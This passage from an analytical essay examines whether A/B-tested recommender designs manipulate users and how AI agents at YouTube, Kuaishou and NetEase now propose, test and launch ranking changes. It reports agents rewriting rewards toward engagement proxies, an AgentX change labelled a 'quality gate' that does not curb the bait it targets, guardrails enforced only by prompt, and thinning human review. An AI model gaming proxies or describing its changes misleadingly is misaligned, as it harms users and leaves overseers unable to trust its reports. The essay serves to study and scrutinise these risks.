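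Christiano's essay has a similar gap. In its second half, he argues that a search for policies that perform well may find some that seek influence, because performing well is a good way to gain it. He says this concern applies whether the trial and error is done by gradient descent or by engineers making adjustments. But the policies he describes understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to specific goals, which a badge or a cancellation page cannot do. Evidence that A/B tests favour exploitative pages therefore shows that optimizing a proxy can do harm, but we can infer very little from it about whether advanced systems will seek influence.

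### Influence that nobody intended

If a testing programme exploits people but nobody planned this, it is unclear whether to call the result manipulation. Carroll and colleagues cite one definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Under that definition, an engineer who wants more people to return and has never considered why a message works may not be manipulating anyone.

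Leaving intent out altogether creates a different problem, because accidents can then count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that does something covert and harmful while trying actions at random. Its objective may reward the behaviour, but it seems wrong to call a single accident manipulation. They want to separate such accidents from systematic behaviour that serves some outcome.

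An A/B test provides a natural point to draw this line. Before the test, the company may not know that a message makes people feel guilty about staying away, or even that it will bring them back. Once the message has won and the company has launched it, the company keeps sending it because it works, even if nobody has found out how, so any harm to users is no longer a one-off accident of experimentation.

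Carroll and colleagues also cite Ashton's definition of intent, which is modelled on criminal law. It requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. A company that launches a notification because it raised retention in an A/B test meets all four conditions for that result. It had the control version as an alternative, measured the increase, expected it to continue, and profited from it. If the notification also causes guilt or lost sleep, the company may not meet the conditions of observing and foreseeing those effects, because it never measured them.

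This lets a company avoid intent by choosing what not to measure, which is a good reason to accept the broader view, mentioned earlier, that a person can manipulate others by pursuing an aim recklessly. A company is reckless if it has reason to suspect that a design works by exploiting people and launches it without checking. Launching a faster-loading page after an ordinary test, for example, is not reckless. The HH update looks reckless in this sense.

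An engineer who launches a design may see only that retention rose by 0.1% and that no guardrail failed. She can still ask why the design works, and she is responsible for what she knowingly puts in it, but she can't see the combined effect of a hundred launches by other teams. The executives who choose the north-star metric, decide which guardrails to use and control the holdouts can investigate that effect, so they should answer for it.

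Most US state and federal rules on deceptive trade practices don't require proof of intent, according to Carroll and colleagues, although intent is very hard to prove where it is required. They also cite Willis, who argued in 2020 that AI systems designed to maximize profit will inevitably manipulate consumers, and that enforcement will be very difficult unless the law and its standards of evidence change. Test records could make enforcement easier in one respect, because they show which alternatives a company had and what it knew when it chose.

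A company that wants to know whether its users accept its influence can ask them before and after. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. If the time people spent differed greatly from the time they had wanted to spend, the company would have a reason to examine the designs that won its tests in the meantime. Once it had asked, it could no longer claim to have seen only the metrics. The answers would not settle every case, though, because the influence itself may lead a person to approve of the change.

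## What changes when AI agents run the experiments?

In 2026 several companies described AI agents that do much of the engineering work on their recommender systems. The agents, which are large language models with access to software tools, propose changes, write the code, start tests and read the results. They may shift three of the five premises of the selection argument, because they influence which candidates a company tries, how strongly it selects among them, and who has a chance to reject a winner. They don't affect the other two premises, which concern how easily people change and what a retention metric counts.

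### YouTube's two agents

The system that Wang and colleagues built at YouTube automates the upper level of the two-level formula, the search for a better configuration. A shared Experiment Journal stores every configuration the system has tried, its score on logged data and, if it reached live users, its effect on the north-star metrics. The work runs as follows:

1. An engineer gives the offline agent a research idea.
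2. The offline agent wakes every five minutes, reads the journal and proposes changes, typically about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand. Each proposal contains the change and a brief explanation of why it might help.
3. Software trains the changed models and scores them on a proxy. For a new network design or training algorithm, the proxy is the model's error. For a new reward definition, it can be how well the model's predictions match which videos people go on to watch for a long time.
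4. Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates, taking earlier live results into account. It sends the best to live tests and ends the tests of those that have dropped down the ranking.
5. The online agent collects the north-star metrics and writes them into the journal for both agents to use.
6. An engineer reviews the final metrics.

The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten by hand. The language model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost about $20,000 over six months, excluding the computing needed to train the ranking models. If that weekly pace held throughout, the language model cost less than $8 per experiment.

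Wang and colleagues report nine changes on two parts of YouTube. Six raised the site-wide metric by 0.03% to 0.08%, with most gains around 0.05%. The other three had no detectable effect on it, although two were meant to speed up training. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the site-wide metric, and 73% on the metric for that part of the site. This comparison covers only changes that launched, so it doesn't show how many failures each method produced.

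### An agent rewrites the reward

The agent that works on rewards begins by querying user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also get more watch time. It can draw on about 100 signals, including watch time, survey answers and measures of retention. YouTube's engineers had defined the reward as

(factor A + factor B) × expression C

and the agent changed it to

new factor × (factor A + factor B) × expression C

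The new factor depends on a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Wang and colleagues don't say what the other terms measure. The new factor multiplies everything else, so it can change the value of every recorded action. If it were 0.5 for a passive viewer and 1 for an active one, the passive viewer's actions would count half as much as the same actions by the active viewer.

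The new reward could make the product better or worse for users. It might stop the model from learning that autoplay succeeds with people who have fallen asleep, or it might favour videos that provoke people into arguing in the comments. The live test showed only that the reward raised the site-wide metric by 0.05%.

The agents also tuned four numbers in an existing reward definition, this time without any offline proxy. They tried settings on live users, read the north-star metrics and tried again, so live results alone determined what the ranking model was trained to maximize. In two weeks they found a combination that improved both the site-wide and the local metric, which engineers had failed to do in several months.

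However, YouTube's ranking model is itself a long-horizon learner, trained by value-based reinforcement learning, so this case does not show selection working without one. The live tests determine which reward is used, and the model learns to earn it over a series of recommendations. If the reward is flawed, such a model can exploit the flaw more thoroughly than one that predicts only the next click.

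### Where people decide at Kuaishou and NetEase

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, described its AgentX system in June 2026. In September, *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) described a system for DASHEN, a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. At both companies, people decide in a launch review whether a tested change should go to all users.

| | YouTube | Kuaishou (AgentX) | NetEase (AutoLR) |
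|---|---|---|---|
| What software does | Proposes and codes changes, trains models, runs live tests | Proposes and codes changes, configures live tests, gives a verdict on each | Proposes and codes changes, trains models, evaluates them on logged data |
| What people do | Supply the idea, review the final metrics | Approve ideas, create each A/B test, authorize wider rollout, hold the launch review | Choose what enters A/B tests, hold the launch review |
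| How guardrails work | Written into the online agent's prompt | Combined score, with exceptions for large gains | Fixed limits that no gain can offset |

In three weeks, AgentX produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 qualified for launch. Each of the three AgentX workers ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. However, 5.1% of engineers' ideas reached launch, while 2.7% of the agents' ideas did.

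Very few of the 268 rejected ideas were turned down because they looked harmful. *AgentX* attributes 64.7% of the rejections to conflicts with other experiments over the same settings, and only 1.2%, about three ideas, to a weak hypothesis, a guardrail risk or a likely null result. But the team gave each idea only one reason and checked for conflicts first, so a risky idea that also had a conflict would have counted only as a conflict.

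AutoLR had completed 1,586 offline evaluations by the time of its audit. Routine iterations cost 3 to 4 yuan each in model fees after NetEase moved them to cheaper language models. Nine launch reviews recorded gains in live tests. NetEase did not keep complete records linking each live test to the offline candidate it tested, so Zhang and colleagues could not check how well the offline scores predicted the live results.

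### A quality gate that does not measure quality

One AgentX experiment shows how an agent can identify a risk to users and still handle it poorly. The agent proposed ranking videos higher if people tend to share, save or replay them. It used the formula

score = B × (1 + βP)

where B is the video's base score, P measures sharing, saving and replaying, and β sets how much they count. In the live test, watch time rose by 0.021%, but the number of active devices fell by 0.023% and several measures of variety also fell slightly. The evaluation agent concluded that the formula was also boosting low-quality, bait-like videos that people share.

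For the next version, the agent replaced P with max(P − τ, 0), where τ is a threshold, and called this a quality gate. It also changed the base score to focus on watch time and varied β with how active each user was. Watch time rose by 0.071%, and *AgentX* reports that user-experience guardrails stayed stable.

The gate removes the bonus from videos with a low P, but the problem was bait with a high P. Suppose β is 0.5, a bait video has a P of 0.8 and a sincere one has 0.4. The original formula gives the bait video a 40% bonus and the sincere one 20%. With a threshold of 0.3, the bonuses become 25% and 5%. If the base scores are equal, the bait video's lead grows from about 17% to 19%. The other changes may have reduced bait, but the published results for the second version don't include the measures of variety that fell in the first. A reviewer who saw only the term "quality gate" and the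 watch-time gain would probably approve the change.

### Few new ideas

*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how inventive such agents are. Agents built on three language models tried to improve six existing recommendation models, with 12 hours for each attempt. They improved accuracy on held-back data by 16.1% on average.

The agents did this mostly through routine engineering. Of 4,425 experiments, 91.7% were refinements such as averaging the predictions of several models or adjusting numerical settings. The remaining 8.3% changed the algorithm itself, and only 1.0%, about 44 experiments, changed the objective the model learned. When the researchers supplied ideas from published papers and winning competition entries, one agent did 13.35% better than with its own ideas. YouTube's agent also tended to propose tiny changes, such as a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11,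 until engineers told it to explore.

Given these results, current agents probably won't often invent new ways of exploiting users. But the study probably understates how often they change objectives in practice. Tian and colleagues judged every attempt by the same measure of accuracy, so an agent could not gain by redefining success, whereas YouTube tells one of its agents to redefine it. Agents can also contribute to harmful selection without inventing anything, by adjusting a reward that already favours compulsive use or implementing a manipulative idea from a person or a competitor.

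Kuaishou has also paired AgentX with an agent that studies individual users, which an ordinary A/B test does not do. In the published example, this agent infers that a user who works as a driver and has searched for car prices would be interested in car ads. AgentX used the agent's suggestions to boost such ads for individual users, and revenue rose by 4.7% in a large group. The boost may help someone shopping for a car, but the same process could target a gambler with betting ads, and the revenue figure would look just as good.

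### More experiments on the same users

AI agents can produce more candidates to test, but the number of users stays the same. Two versions of the same ranking model usually can't share a user, because only one can order that person's feed. If a company tests ten times as many versions on the same traffic, each gets a tenth of the users and the standard error becomes about 3.2 times as large. YouTube's result for the new reward had a standard error of about 0.015%. If that rose to 0.048%, a test would detect a true gain of 0.05% less than a fifth of the time.

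The online agent therefore has to ration live tests, and most of the additional selection is based on offline proxies. For reward definitions, this can mean favouring models that predict long watches. As with a surrogate index, screening more candidates on a proxy makes it more likely that one wins because of the proxy's errors. YouTube's agents can correct some of these errors by consulting past live results, but only if the mistakes show up in the north-star metrics.

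The agents also learn what to propose next. In *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system from researchers partly at Kuaishou, people define the permitted types of change and software decides which type to try. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each type from its past results and picks the type with the highest draw. Suppose one type has succeeded in 8 of 20 trials and another in 1 of 20. If each also starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the first type gets the higher draw more than 99% of the time. This is efficient if the successes are real improvements, but if one type succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the metric, the software will direct most of its trials to that type.

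Chance errors can also accumulate. AutoLR makes a change the baseline for later experiments if it improves the offline score enough in a single run, so lucky changes can build up. Zhang and colleagues call this the KEEP ratchet. In one of the app's two feeds, 4.7% of candidates improved the score by at least 0.001, but nobody knows how many of these gains were real because NetEase had switched off the system's noise calibration. If chance errors had a standard deviation of 0.0006, 4.8% of candidates with no effect would still show a gain that large. The ratchet is a weaker reason to expect manipulation than a biased metric is, because lucky changes mainly add random drift to traits that nobody measures.

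With faster cycles, a company also makes more decisions before it sees the holdout results that could correct them. At 100 experiments a week, it runs 2,600 before getting the first results from a six-month holdout, compared with 26 to 260 at the manual pace.

### Reviewing what agents launch

Agents could make changes easier to review. YouTube's offline agent has to attach an explanation to every proposal, which gives reviewers something to question. Reading 100 explanations a week at five minutes each would take one person just over eight hours, and reading only those for changes close to launch would take much less. But engineers only have to supply the research idea and review the final metrics, so a change can reach launch without anyone reading the agent's explanation.

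An explanation can also be wrong. AgentX guards against this in its offline experiments with model designs by requiring the agent to state beforehand how each change is supposed to work and to name an observation that would confirm it. In one case, a new component came with a small gain in accuracy, but the training logs showed that the component was almost inactive, so the system did not record the gain as a success. After a one-line repair, the component worked and the gain was about seven times larger.

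A company could apply the same rule to changes in users' behaviour. If an agent predicts that a reward will bring people back by helping them find videos they value, it should also predict that users will report more value in surveys. If visits rise but reported value doesn't, the company has a reason to hold the launch until someone understands why visits rose.

YouTube's published guardrail is weaker than AutoLR's limits, which are part of fixed code that the language model can't overrule. The prompt for YouTube's online agent contains the line "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%", without naming the metric, and Wang and colleagues don't describe any separate software that enforces it. The limit is also 20 times the size of a typical site-wide gain, so small harms could stay under it and add up over many launches.

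As experiments multiply, human reviewers can also examine a smaller share of them carefully. In the earlier example of accumulating designs, a company ran 10,000 tests a year. Twenty exploitative designs passed, reviewers stopped 10, and the other 10 launched. Suppose agents raise the number of tests to 50,000 and the same reviewers can examine only a fifth of the winners as carefully as before. Then 100 exploitative designs pass, the reviewers stop 10, and 90 launch. Exploitative launches increase ninefold when tests increase fivefold, even if the agents' intentions and the share of bad proposals stay the same. Companies can avoid this by limiting launches to the number that people can examine.

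### What the papers measure

Wang and colleagues say their system aims at long-term user satisfaction, but they also describe its rewards as targeting long-term engagement. They don't name the north-star metrics, so readers can't tell whether the 0.05% gains mean people were happier, watched for longer or came back more often.

Kuaishou reports that its main-feed launches raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561% in total. NetEase reports how many users viewed content, how much they viewed and for how long. None of these measures shows whether people wanted to spend the extra time. The diversity measures and user-experience guardrails in *AgentX* come closer to users' interests, but they don't show whether people regret using the app or feel they have lost control of their use.

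Ling and colleagues report one live test, which lasted seven days on an advertising platform. Revenue rose by 0.534% and exposure by 0.559%. If exposure counts the ads shown, revenue per ad barely changed, so the gain could have come from showing more ads. Google and Pandora needed months to measure how people react to seeing more ads.

YouTube already has some of the missing evidence, since its agent can use survey answers, among other signals, to build a reward. The company could publish how each of the nine changes affected those answers and the north-star metrics.
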